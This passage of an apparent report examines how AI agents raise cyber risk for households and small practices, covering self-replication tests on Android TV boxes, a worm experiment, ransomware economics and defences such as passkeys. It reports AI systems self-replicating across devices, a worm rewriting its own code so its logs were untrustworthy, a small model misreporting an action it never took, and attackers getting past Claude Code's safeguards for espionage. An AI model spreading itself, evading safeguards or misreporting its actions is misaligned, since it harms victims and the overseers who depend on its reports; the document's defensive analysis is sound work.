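Attacking a company network takes many more steps than attacking a website with one flaw, because the intruder may have to pass through several machines to reach anything valuable. In the AISI trials described in the previous section, the best model completed an average of 9.8 of 32 steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also describes a second test, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery.

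In these trials, performance rose with the logarithm of computation, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps. AISI found no level at which the gains stopped, so the model could exceed 9.8 steps with more computation.

In a nine-person practice, an attacker may need only two or three steps to get from the receptionist's laptop to the appointment book. An agent that stalls a third of the way through a 32-step attack on a corporate network might complete this shorter one. But the steps differ in difficulty, so nobody can calculate its chance of success on the short attack from its score on the long one.

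### Models on television boxes

Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, asked whether a model could spread through household gadgets without any big graphics cards. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports several separate measurements and a forecast based on them.

The researchers first bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes at about $55 each. Each box was too small to hold a useful model on its own, so they split a free Google model with 26 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) across all 15. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly a thousand words an hour. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, the researchers divided up and installed this model by hand.

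In another test, a small model with 9 billion parameters installed a language model and got it running on eight of nine types of hardware. This matters because ordinary malicious software fails on devices its author didn't plan for, whereas a model can read the error messages and try something else.

The researchers tested spreading on eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only free model to complete every step. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. According to 量子位, it installed a different model with 8 billion parameters on them, rather than itself. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence. Their success at the set-up task rose from 45% to as much as 84% when earlier copies left notes for later ones, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small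 AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.

None of the eight devices required a password on the connection that the worm used. The researchers accept that this makes the results an upper bound, and they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026). Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps.

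Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, was harsher. Nolan reports that he called the experiment "engineered to succeed" on X, because the researchers' own software launched the agents, instructed them to spread and gave them unlocked devices. He is right that the test provides almost no evidence about breaking into a television box. But criminals already know how to do that. Kimwolf, a criminal network of hijacked devices, had infected more than two million at its peak, mostly cheap Android boxes and routers. The experiment does provide some evidence on the new question of what a model could do once it was on such a device.

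Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer are forecast to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, if they keep improving at the same rate. Zhou and Freeman think small models that can spread by themselves may be possible soon after that. They expect such a program to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days, and to be hard to remove because it would have no central computer to switch off.

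The researchers also calculated that a network the size of Kimwolf, divided into groups of 15 boxes, could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but their combined speed would only equal that of some 40 high-end data-centre chips, 量子位 reports. A criminal could rent 40 such chips for $100 to $160 an hour at the cloud prices that Air and colleagues quote. Hijacked gadgets would therefore add little to an attacker's power, but they are attractive because no cloud company could cut off access to them.

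A model running on a single cheap device can perform badly. Saxton, a blogger, put a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that runs his house lights, with three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It obeyed the rules, but then reported switching on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. The trial lasted only one evening and the model was far weaker than the ones Anthropic tested, but it is about what fits comfortably in a gadget today.

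A family whose television box became part of such a network might lose only some electricity and broadband speed. The larger risk is to the other devices in the house. The Toronto worm needed one infected machine inside a network to start from, and the box would give it that foothold in the home network.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals and spies have used agents too. Guan and colleagues cite what they call the first documented large-scale espionage campaign run by AI, which Anthropic disclosed. The attackers got around the safeguards of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which then did 80–90% of the work on its own, including finding weaknesses, collecting passwords and stealing data. Much of the work it automated is the same work that used to make small organisations such as dental practices too expensive to attack, although a campaign of this sort isn't aimed at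 them.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that AI that writes new exploits in bulk gets too much attention, and that the greater danger is attackers moving faster at every stage of an attack, and against more of a victim's systems, with fewer resources. If so, a small target should worry more about an increase in ordinary attacks than about new kinds of attack.

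Even when an attack looks like the work of an agent alone, the victim can't easily establish that no person took part, because whoever chose the victim and started the agent may have left no trace on the victim's computers. An AI company can judge this better when the attacker rents its model, because it has records of that use. Anthropic's evidence comes from watching people abuse its own products, so it would not cover an attacker who used a downloaded model like the one in the Toronto worm.

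Investigators who have only the damaged machines must look for indirect signs. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual activity on graphics cards, newly installed software for running a model, and network scanning. Most of these appear only if the agent installs a model on the victim's machine. A ransomware attacker's agent would probably work from a rented server instead, so it needn't leave them. The Palisade agents also varied their methods from one run to the next, so a pattern from one attack may not help investigators recognise another.

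The agent's own records can also be unreliable. In the Toronto experiments the worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so the researchers didn't trust its logs and checked each machine directly to see whether the worm controlled it. A practice that is trying to reopen after an attack is unlikely to check its machines this carefully.

### From the laboratory to the house and the practice

These tests had no defenders, so they are a poor guide to what would happen at a bank, but a fairer one for small targets like the family and the practice, whose networks nobody watches. Air and colleagues found that an agent needed 30 to 60 minutes to take over a server and set up a copy of itself, and they cite a median of ten days for a business to detect an intruder. The practice might first learn of an intruder from the ransom demand. However, the Toronto network lacked basic antivirus software, which the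 practice's office computers probably have, and these results don't show how often that software would have stopped the worm.

The planted flaws matter more, because a result from a network where every machine is vulnerable exaggerates how many of the family's devices an agent could take over. The family's phones install their own patches and may have no known flaw on most days. The practice is in a worse position because of its X-ray computer. The Toronto test included machines running old versions of Windows, and one of the planted flaws was the one that WannaCry had used. Copies of the Toronto worm also passed on any passwords they found, so if the practice's staff use the same password on several computers, one neglected machine could give an intruder access to others that the practice manager had patched on time.

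Newer models should do better than the ones in these tests. The Toronto model was a free one from 2025, and most of its failures were coding mistakes, which models have quickly become better at avoiding. In the Palisade tests, one Claude model almost never finished the copying, but another from nine months later usually did, which suggests how quickly such a weakness can disappear. A repeat of the Toronto experiment with a current model would probably leave fewer than ten machines uncompromised.

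A home router normally refuses connections from the internet that no device in the house has asked for, so even an agent running a better model can't simply reach the family's printer or laptop from outside. None of these experiments tested that barrier. The Toronto worm started inside the network, the Palisade agents received the address of a server they could already reach, and Anthropic's imitation devices sat on the same isolated network as the worm. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens after an agent gets in than of how likely it is to get in.

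An agent could still get in if someone in the family opened a malicious attachment, or if the television box came with malware already installed. It could also attack the unpatched router. The practice has the same weaknesses, and perhaps one more if it lets its imaging supplier connect remotely to maintain the X-ray computer. An agent could use that connection to reach the X-ray computer directly, and that is the practice's most vulnerable machine.

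## What ransomware against small organisations shows

Criminals have been breaking into practices like this one for years, mostly without agents, and ransomware provides the best evidence of how they do it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study of security incidents by the American telecoms company, describes ransomware gangs as attacking many targets in the hope that some will pay. The gangs care more about whether a victim has a leaked password or an unpatched device than about its industry or revenue. An attacker with cheap agents would probably choose victims in much the same way.

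Ransomware is also hard to miss. The practice would notice if an intruder locked its appointment book, but it might never find out about one who only copied its patient records.

The evidence covers organisations, not households. Verizon also counts every organisation with fewer than 1,000 employees as small, which puts the nine-person practice in the same group as a factory with 900 workers and an IT department.

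### From break-in to payment

Ransomware gangs often buy access to a network from criminals called initial access brokers, who break in and sell the way in to others. Verizon examined the brokers' offers and found that access through an ordinary user's account typically cost about $700, and through an administrator's account about $1,300. The most common offer was access to a VPN, which staff use to connect to the office network from elsewhere.

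Leaked passwords help attackers get this access. Verizon compared a list of ransomware victims with records of leaked login details and found a leak within the year for 73% of them. Half of those victims had a leak in the 95 days before the gang named them publicly.

Once inside, the intruder usually looks for an administrator's password, moves to other machines, copies valuable files and encrypts the originals, which makes them unreadable without a key. This takes fewer steps at the practice than at a large company, and nobody at the practice is watching for intruders.

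The gang then demands money. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (Sophos, 2026), a survey by a security software vendor, found that demands rise steeply with the victim's revenue, which suggests that attackers look up what each victim can afford. *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026) reports that some gangs now use chatbots for the first stages of negotiation. Using chatbots lowers *m*, the cost of turning a break-in into money.

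Gangs also threaten people directly. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 37% of victim organisations said attackers had threatened employees' relatives or friends. The practice's payroll files probably contain every employee's home address.

Small victims differ from large ones at several of these steps:

| | Smaller organisations | Larger organisations |
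|---|---|---|
| Median number of login leaks in a year (Verizon) | 7 | about 20 |
| Stopped the attack before encryption or extortion (Sophos: 100–250 and 3,001–5,000 employees) | 34% | 46% |
| Median demand (Sophos: revenue under $50 million and over $5 billion) | $140,000 | $5.7 million |
| Median payment (same groups) | $50,000 | $5.7 million |
| Median share of the demand paid, among those who paid (same groups) | 95% | 83% |

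The median demand on the smaller organisations was $140,000, but the median payment was $50,000. Those who paid typically handed over 95% of what the gang had asked for, so the gap probably arose because the victims who faced smaller demands were the ones who paid.

### Whether small organisations are likelier victims

About 96% of the ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew had fewer than 1,000 employees. Nearly all organisations are small, so this doesn't show that gangs prefer small ones.

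Suppose 99.8% of firms have fewer than 1,000 employees, which is roughly the American proportion among firms with any staff. Out of 10,000 firms, 9,980 are small and 20 are large. If ransomware hits 100 of them in the proportions that Verizon found, the victims are 96 small firms and 4 large ones. The risk is just under 1% for a small firm and 20% for a large one, so a large firm is about 21 times as likely to be a victim. (The 100 victims are invented, but the ratio doesn't depend on how many there are.)

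The ratio depends heavily on the 99.8% figure. It would be about 8 if 99.5% of firms were small, and about 42 if 99.9% were. But large firms have the higher risk as long as small firms make up more than 96% of all firms, which they surely do.

So the 96% figure doesn't show that small firms are more likely than large ones to be victims, and if the recorded cases are typical, they are less likely to be. Verizon nonetheless describes small organisations as disproportionately affected. The strongest figures for that view are in Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report Small- and Medium-Sized Business Snapshot* (2025), which found ransomware in 88% of breaches at small organisations and 39% at large ones.

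Those percentages cover only organisations that had already suffered a breach, so they don't show how likely a breach is. Large organisations have more breaches of other kinds. For example, employees' mistakes caused 18% of their breaches but only 1% of those at small organisations. Large organisations also have staff who look for quiet intrusions. If a small firm discovers a breach only when its files won't open, nearly all the breaches it knows about will be ransomware.

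Gangs attack large firms at a higher rate, but most of their victims are small, so the base rate also doesn't support the older belief that gangs leave small organisations alone. A large firm has many more accounts and computers to attack. One with 5,000 employees has more than 500 times as many people who might open a malicious attachment as the practice does. If its risk is only about 20 times as high, it is much better protected per person. The practice's risk could be well above or below the average for firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, and the 96% figure doesn't show which.

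Unreported cases probably make the ratio of 21 too high. Verizon collects cases from investigators, insurers, police forces and others, so its data will miss a practice that wipes its computers and reopens without contacting any of them. But for small and large firms to face equal risk, there would have to be about 20 unrecorded small victims for every recorded one, even if every large victim were recorded. So many missing cases seem unlikely among firms with hundreds of employees, but less unlikely among the smallest.

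Laws that require reporting may not fill this gap. Since May 2025, Australia has required some organisations to report ransom payments to the government within 72 hours. The rule covers only those that operate critical infrastructure or have a yearly turnover of at least A$3 million, so it could exempt a small dental practice.

Gangs may also have invented some of the recorded victims. They publish lists of organisations they claim to have attacked, partly to impress other criminals. When Verizon compared such lists with payments to the gangs' known cryptocurrency wallets, the typical gang had received payments from only about 9% of its announced victims. Verizon had expected a higher percentage and suspects that gangs made up a significant share of the victims.

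A survey of ordinary businesses avoids some of these problems because it doesn't start from known victims. In the British government survey described in the first section, 3% of businesses reported any cyber crime other than phishing in the past year. Ransomware is only part of that, so at most about 3% noticed a ransomware crime. The 3% yearly chance in the earlier made-up calculation for the practice was therefore somewhat high for 2025.

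### What victims pay and lose

In Verizon's 2026 data, which cover November 2024 to October 2025, 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, up from 65% a year earlier. The median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. The 2025 report put the earlier median at $115,000, which would make the change a rise, but Verizon has since added data from companies that negotiate and trace ransom payments and has revised its earlier medians.

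Surveys of victims find that more of them pay. In the Sophos survey, 48% of the organisations whose data was encrypted paid. The figure was 54% in Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), and 59% in the survey that Pogorelec describes. The surveys cover different groups, so averaging their percentages would be a mistake. Sophos's percentage, for example, leaves out victims who stopped the attack before their data was encrypted and so had less reason to pay. Sophos's median payment of $769,000 is more than five times Verizon's, probably because Sophos surveyed only organisations with at least 100 employees.

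We can put these numbers into the attacker's calculation from the second section. If a gang buys access for $700, the average ransom has to exceed about $2,300 to cover the purchase when 31% of victims pay, and about $7,800 when only 9% pay. A practice that would pay $5,000 is worth attacking in the first case but not in the second.

This calculation ignores the gang's other costs, and access to a dental practice probably sells for less than $700. The 9% is also probably too low, because the list of victims includes some the gang invented and omits some who paid before the gang could name them. But the calculation suggests that the price of access has partly protected victims who can pay only a few thousand dollars. If an agent could break in by itself for $10 per victim, an average ransom of about $110 would cover that cost even if only 9% paid.

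The security researcher Bob McArdle expects a change of this kind. According to Coker, he told a conference in November 2026 that AI tools are making break-ins easier and will reduce the value of what brokers sell. He thinks brokers will respond by selling a later step in an attack, the move from an ordinary account to an administrator's.

Verizon says the ransom market is slowly declining, partly because victims have become better at recovering. This is only partly good news for small organisations, because Verizon also expects gangs that earn less from each victim to look for more victims. AI agents would make those extra victims cheaper to reach.

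A ransom is only part of what an attack costs. Sophos's respondents reported a median recovery cost of $375,000 and a mean of $1.7 million, not counting any ransom. Both figures are far too high as estimates for a nine-person practice, and a few very large losses pull up the mean.

Verizon's *Cybersecurity insights for SMBs* (2026), drawing on a study of about 70,000 cyber-insurance claims, reports that in the worst 2.5% of cases, a data breach cost a small or medium-sized business more than 7% of its revenue. For a hypothetical practice that takes in £1 million a year, that is more than £70,000.

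If the practice had a 3% chance of a breach each year, and its losses followed the same pattern, its chance of such a loss would be about 1 in 1,300 a year. If cheap agents raised the chance of a breach to 15%, the chance of such a loss would rise to about 1 in 270. The claims cover all kinds of breaches and come only from insured businesses. Uninsured businesses may do worse, since insurers often require basic precautions and pay for expert help.

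Insurance claims also leave out most of the harm to people whose records leak. National Public Data, a company with a handful of employees, collected personal information for background checks. After a breach in 2024, criminals offered 2.9 billion of its records for sale.

### Stolen passwords, emails and unpatched flaws

Verizon and Sophos seem to disagree about how attackers get in. In Verizon's 2026 data, software flaws were the most common way in, at 31% of all breaches, compared with 13% for stolen login details. Flaws were also the most common way into small organisations, at 26%, followed by stolen login details at 13% and phishing at 9%.

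In the Sophos survey, 26% of victims blamed a malicious email, 24% blamed phishing and 23% blamed stolen login details. Another 18% blamed a software flaw, down from 32% a year earlier.

The two studies cover different attacks. Verizon's percentages include all kinds of breaches, including spying, which relied on software flaws 70% of the time in Verizon's previous yearly data. But spying can't explain the result for small organisations, because nearly all of their attackers wanted money. Sophos asked only about ransomware, and it included attacks that the victim stopped before any encryption, as 41% of respondents did. If attacks that start with an email are easier to stop, including the stopped attacks would raise email's share.

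The methods differ too. Verizon compiles case records from nearly a hundred contributors, including firms that investigate break-ins. Sophos commissioned interviews with IT and security managers between January and March 2026 about attacks in the previous 12 months. A manager may remember a suspicious email more readily than a flaw in the firewall.

The categories also overlap. Suppose a receptionist types a password into a fake login page, and a gang uses that password a month later to enter the network. The manager might call this phishing, while an investigator who sees only the login might record it as a stolen password.

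The disagreement is smaller for ransomware at small organisations. Verizon reports that 38% of these victims had compromised login details and 29% had unpatched flaws in edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, which connect a network to the internet. Sophos reports that 67% of the causes in 661 incidents its staff handled involved obtaining or misusing somebody's login.

Ransomware attackers therefore probably get in through passwords more often than through unpatched devices, even in Verizon's data. But the 29% is high enough that the practice can't neglect its router. Sophos sells email security, so it has a commercial interest in this question, though its emphasis on logins fits Verizon's figures for small victims.

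### The claim that AI is linked to 84% of attacks

In October 2026, news outlets reported a much larger role for AI, including CBS News in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The number comes from a yearly survey by Semperis (2026), the same one Pogorelec describes. Semperis sells products that protect login systems and help organisations recover from attacks. It surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

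The article's opening sentence makes a narrower claim than its headline, that criminals used AI in attacks on 84% of the surveyed victims. This is a share of victims, not of attacks. The difference matters because 69% of the organisations had suffered more than one successful attack within a year. If ten organisations each suffer four attacks, and eight of the ten each believe that AI played a part in one of its attacks, AI is linked to 80% of the victims but only 20% of the attacks.

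A victim often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, because an agent may leave little sign on the damaged machines. "Linked to AI" could also mean anything from an agent that carried out the whole break-in to a criminal who asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email.

Proofpoint, which sells email security, found that 65% of ransomware victims thought AI had made the attack more effective. In its summary, Proofpoint writes that victims "confirmed" this, but victims can rarely confirm what the attacker did and can only report an impression. The headline of Palmer (2026), *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, is more careful because it presents the finding as what victims say.

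An earlier working paper, from 2025, attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks to criminals using AI. Its publisher withdrew it that autumn after security researchers criticised the evidence.

Investigators' accounts suggest that agents ran a much smaller share of attacks than 84%. The security company Malwarebytes concluded that intrusions by people at a keyboard still dominated in 2025, CIO Dive reports. Bitdefender did not publish its first investigation of a ransomware attack carried out jointly by a person and an agent until November 2026, according to Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*.

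In the data for Verizon's 2026 report, the median attacker had researched or used AI help with 15 known attack techniques, and some had done so with 40 or 50. Most of the malicious software that criminals developed with AI used techniques already found in existing programs, with a median of 55 known examples. Less than 2.5% of the observations of AI-assisted malicious software involved techniques with one known example or none.

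This is consistent with the 84% figure, because Verizon measured how unusual the techniques were, while Semperis asked whether AI played any part. Most gangs may use AI, and nearly all of those may use it for familiar work. McArdle similarly said that gangs had so far used AI mainly to work faster, such as by finding the most important files in a network they had entered, while the overall process had stayed the same.

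### Ransomware since the new agents

Nearly all these figures describe attacks from before the strongest agents existed. Verizon's data end in October 2025, and Sophos's respondents described attacks up to early 2026. They are a useful baseline for judging whether small organisations become worse off, but they can't show what the agents of late 2026 have done.

Ransomware has increased since then. Black Kite (2026), a company that assesses security risks, counted 24.9% more victims in its latest yearly period than in the one before, with a record 861 in March 2026. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) reports new highs between July and September.

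These totals don't separate small victims from large ones, so the share of small victims could have risen or fallen. AI agents may have contributed to the increase, but so could more gangs or more false claims of attacks.

McArdle expects the larger changes in 2027, including more gangs and a growing trade in stolen data alongside extortion. AI can search the data a gang has copied for records that other criminals would buy. If that trade grows, refusing to pay will do less to make small organisations unprofitable to attack, because a gang could sell the practice's patient records even if the practice restored its files and paid nothing.

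## How far ordinary measures go against each way in

Many small ransomware victims had leaked passwords or unpatched devices, and ordinary precautions exist for both. Some precautions work as well against an AI agent as against a person. Others are less useful against agents because they depend on the attacker being slow or on somebody noticing that a message looks wrong.

### Unpatched devices

Automatic updates narrow the patch gap without anyone having to remember to install them, but there were far more flaws to fix in 2026 than in 2025. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported on 18 November that more than 100,000 flaws had been publicly recorded that year. According to Jørgenrud (2026), in *Antallet sårbarheter har eksplodert*, that is more than double the previous year's total. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 new flaws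 in January and 10,740 in August, and that they say AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery.

Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws recorded in those months. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws.

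The 1.4% is a poor guide to danger, though, because it can fall while attacks increase. Compared with the previous six months, exploited flaws rose by 10% and recorded flaws by 45%, so the percentage fell even though attackers were using more flaws. The website Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now file records of flaws. For the family, the 10% rise matters more than either the 100,000 or the 1.4%.

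Garrity's figures also give a rough idea of how much prompt patching helps:

| Time since the flaw became public | Share of exploited flaws that attackers were already using |
|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 23% |
| 31 days | about 40% |
| 80 days | 50% |

A device that installed every patch on the day the flaw became public would still be exposed to 23% of the flaws that attackers use. Even one that waited 80 days would be exposed to only half of them. These figures depend on a patch being ready on the day of publication, and they give a flaw in an obscure program the same weight as one in Windows. A third of the exploited flaws were in software for running websites, which the family doesn't have but the practice might.

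The time available for patching is shrinking. The 80 days in the table is the median for the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Greig reports that Google's researchers think attackers may be using language models to study patches and turn newly published flaws into attacks. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in a remote-access program. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more within a week.

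Some medical practices had even less time to patch in November. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on OpenEMR, a free program for patient records and appointments that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. VulnCheck, where Baines works, put vulnerable copies of the program online in seven countries as bait. Attackers began exploiting five flaws within 24 hours of the flaws being added to the public record, and the copies received more than 1,000 attacks in about three weeks, from only 12 internet addresses. Baines leaves open whether AI built the attackers' tools. None of the flaws was on the American government's list of exploited flaws, so the list would not have helped a practice decide what to patch first.

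A practice manager who installs updates on quiet afternoons can't keep up with attackers who need only a day to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. If the practice runs its own records server, it would do better to block access to it from the internet, so that only the practice's computers can connect. An unpatched server would still be a risk, but an attacker would have to get into the practice's network first.

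Garrity is less worried about AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws he could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. He concludes that AI's effect has been "real but modest" and that wider access to strong models will probably help defenders more than attackers. However, his data end in June, and attackers sometimes start using a flaw years after its publication.

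### Routers and gadgets that get no more repairs

In April 2026, several governments disclosed a Russian campaign against devices like the family's nine-year-old router, which may never get another patch. According to the FBI's *Russian GRU Exploiting Vulnerable Routers to Steal Sensitive Information* (2026), Russian military intelligence had been using known flaws to take over home and small-office routers since at least 2024.

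The intruders wanted to control where the household's traffic went. Whenever someone opens a website, their device sends the site's name to a lookup service, which returns the numeric address of a computer. The intruders changed the routers' settings so that every phone and laptop in the house sent these requests to lookup services run by the Russians. Most requests got correct answers. For certain services, including Microsoft's webmail, the lookup returned the address of a machine that the intruders controlled. That machine could read passwords and emails if the user clicked past a browser warning about the site's certificate, the digital proof of its identity.

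Russian spies probably have no interest in the family, but the Justice Department says the intruders were indiscriminate at first. They obtained login details for thousands of routers and only then used an automated filter to decide whose traffic was worth intercepting. The NCSC likewise judges in *APT28 exploit routers to enable DNS hijacking operations* (2026) that the campaign was opportunistic.

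This order gets around the problem Herley identified, that an attacker can't tell from outside who is worth the effort. If breaking in takes little enough effort, the attacker can break in everywhere and sort the victims afterwards. A language model could sort them more thoroughly than a filter for certain website names, for example by recognising that one household's emails concern a house purchase. The campaign also shows that attackers can compromise a home router from outside, which none of the laboratory experiments tested.

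With a court's permission, the FBI sent commands to the affected American routers that removed the false settings and blocked the intruders' original way in. The owners didn't have to do anything, so this was a form of inherited protection. However, a factory reset undoes the repair, and it came about two years after the campaign began.

The official advice to owners is to replace routers that no longer get updates, install the latest software on the rest, change the default password and turn off remote management from the internet. Buying a new router is one of the few measures a household can complete in an hour and then largely forget, as long as the router updates itself and the maker keeps supporting it. Laws that require makers to keep supporting their routers are only beginning to help.

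Gadgets such as televisions and doorbells are harder to replace every few years. Many routers can put them on a guest network, which gives them internet access but stops them from reaching the family's laptops. If an agent takes over the television, it has to break through the router to get to the laptops. The practice can similarly let its X-ray computer connect only to the machine that stores the images.

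### Stolen passwords

An attacker can get a password from a company's leaked database, from malware on a laptop, or by luring the user to a fake login page. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that attackers misused login details at some stage in 39% of the breaches Verizon studied. That is three times the share that began with misused login details, because an intruder who gets in by another route often uses passwords to go further.

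If every account has a different password, kept in a password manager, an attacker can't use a password leaked from one company to log in to accounts elsewhere. Two-factor authentication requires a code as well as the password, but a user can still type the code into a fake page, and the attacker can pass it to the real site within seconds.

A passkey removes this weakness. When a user creates one, their phone or computer generates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the website. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature against the public key. The browser will use the passkey only at the web address where the user created it, so an attacker who sets up a fake page at a different address gets nothing usable, even if the user is fooled. A hardware key, a small device that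 plugs into a computer or is held against a phone, works the same way.

Google has published one of the clearest measurements of how much these methods help. In *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (2019), Kurt Thomas and Angelika Moscicki report the share of attempted account takeovers that different login checks blocked:

| | Automated attacks | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
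|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Hardware key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In 2019, Google estimated that only about one user in a million faced targeted attacks, but cheap AI agents could extend these attacks to ordinary people. Text-message codes failed against 24% of targeted attacks and 4% of bulk phishing attacks, while hardware keys didn't fail at all. Hardware keys should keep this advantage, because their protection doesn't depend on how convincing the attacker is.

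In a Microsoft study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer and colleagues (2023) compared business accounts with and without two-factor authentication of any kind. They found that it cut the risk of a takeover by 99.2%, and by 98.6% for accounts whose passwords had already leaked. Organisations that turn it on are probably more careful in other ways too, so some of the difference may not be due to the second factor. But even if the true figure were 90%, few other measures would reduce the risk as much for so little effort.

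An attacker can still get into an account protected by a passkey. After a login, the website gives the browser a token that keeps the user logged in, and a thief who copies the token can use the account without the passkey. The Russian intruders collected such tokens. Many sites also let users who have lost a passkey log in with a password or an emailed link, and an attacker can try the same route. The family should therefore first secure its email and the Apple or Google accounts that store its passkeys, since an attacker can use these to get into its other accounts.

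### Deceived people

A passkey can't stop someone from sending money to a criminal who has persuaded them to. For years, people could often recognise such criminals by their bad grammar or by a story that didn't fit. Several experiments have tested whether people can still recognise them when they use AI.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing. In one group, an AI system using 2024 models researched each person online and wrote the email by itself, and 54% clicked on the link. Emails written by human experts also got 54%, and an ordinary phishing email got 12%. The experiment shows that automated research and writing can beat ordinary phishing by a wide margin. It was too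 small to establish that AI equals the experts, because each group had about 25 people and both 54% figures have a margin of error of around 20 percentage points.

In a later experiment on older people, a much smaller share clicked. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two Californian seniors' groups. Twelve of the volunteers (11%) clicked, or one for every 22 emails. This doesn't mean that older people are harder to fool than students, because the emails to the seniors came from templates, such as an offer of free coffee, while the AI emails in the earlier study drew on each person's work and interests. The seniors also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more cautious.

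Personal details seem to lower people's guard. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails based on public social media posts as more realistic than real phishing emails. The more personal an email was, the less suspicion it aroused. People who have learned to distrust messages that begin "Dear customer" may therefore trust a personalised fake more than they should.

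Getting someone to hand over savings is also much harder than getting them to click on a link, and usually takes a relationship. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared how well an AI system and a trained human could build one. For a week, 22 people each chatted by text with both, not knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. The two partners recommended different apps, which may account for part of the gap. Participants also trusted the AI more, and one called it "a very good listener".

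The same researchers interviewed insiders from criminal groups that run romance scams. About 87% of the workers handled the repetitive early conversations, which a model could take over. But the groups often used trafficked workers, who still cost less than AI companies charged, and kept their most skilled people for the final step of extracting the money. Falling AI prices could remove the cost obstacle fairly soon, though the need for skilled people at the final step may last longer.

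Voices are no more reliable than text. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) played pairs of clips to 304 listeners. When one clip was a clone of the voice in the other, listeners typically took them for the same person about 80% of the time. Another 300 people judged whether the voices in single clips were real, and correctly identified the AI voices 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

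Listeners in a larger experiment accepted fewer clones, but also fewer genuine recordings. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected judgements from 1,290 listeners, who heard a clone as the same person as the original in 59% of responses and accepted two real recordings of the same person in 69%. The clone was therefore about 85% as convincing as the real person. The ratio was almost the same in Barrington and colleagues' experiment, where the median listener accepted 83% of clones and 100% of genuine pairs.

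Neither experiment resembles a call from a frightened relative. Most of the clips were short and most of the speakers were strangers to the listeners, and people recognise familiar voices better. But the listeners weren't being pressed to send money quickly. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used clips from the openings of scam calls, and its 22 participants did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. The test was small, but it gives the family no reason to rely on hearing the difference.

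#### Training and checking

Training people to spot phishing helped little in the largest trial. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes ten simulated phishing campaigns sent to more than 19,500 health workers. Those who had recently taken the yearly training were no less likely to fall for the emails. A short lesson shown right after someone clicked a bad link lowered the average failure rate by only about 2%.

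*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result, a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months of regular simulations and immediate feedback. The San Diego trial seems more trustworthy because it compared trained and untrained people over the same period. A fall over time can have other causes, and about a quarter of the employees in the second study were on leave in any given week during part of it. Staff may also learn to recognise the simulations without getting better at recognising real attacks.

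Even training that worked this well would leave the practice exposed. If each of its nine people has an 8% chance of clicking on a certain phishing email, and they act independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 53%. Halving each person's chance to 4% still leaves a 31% chance that someone clicks.

A better approach is to confirm any request involving money by calling a number already known to be genuine. If a caller who sounds like a daughter asks for money, the parent hangs up and rings the daughter's number saved in their phone. If a supplier emails new bank details, the practice manager calls the number on an old invoice. The quality of the imitation then doesn't matter, because the parent or manager is no longer talking to the imitator. Good trials of this habit are hard to find, but it is difficult to see how a better language model would defeat it. An attacker could still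 succeed by taking over the real person's phone number, or by persuading the victim that there is no time to call.

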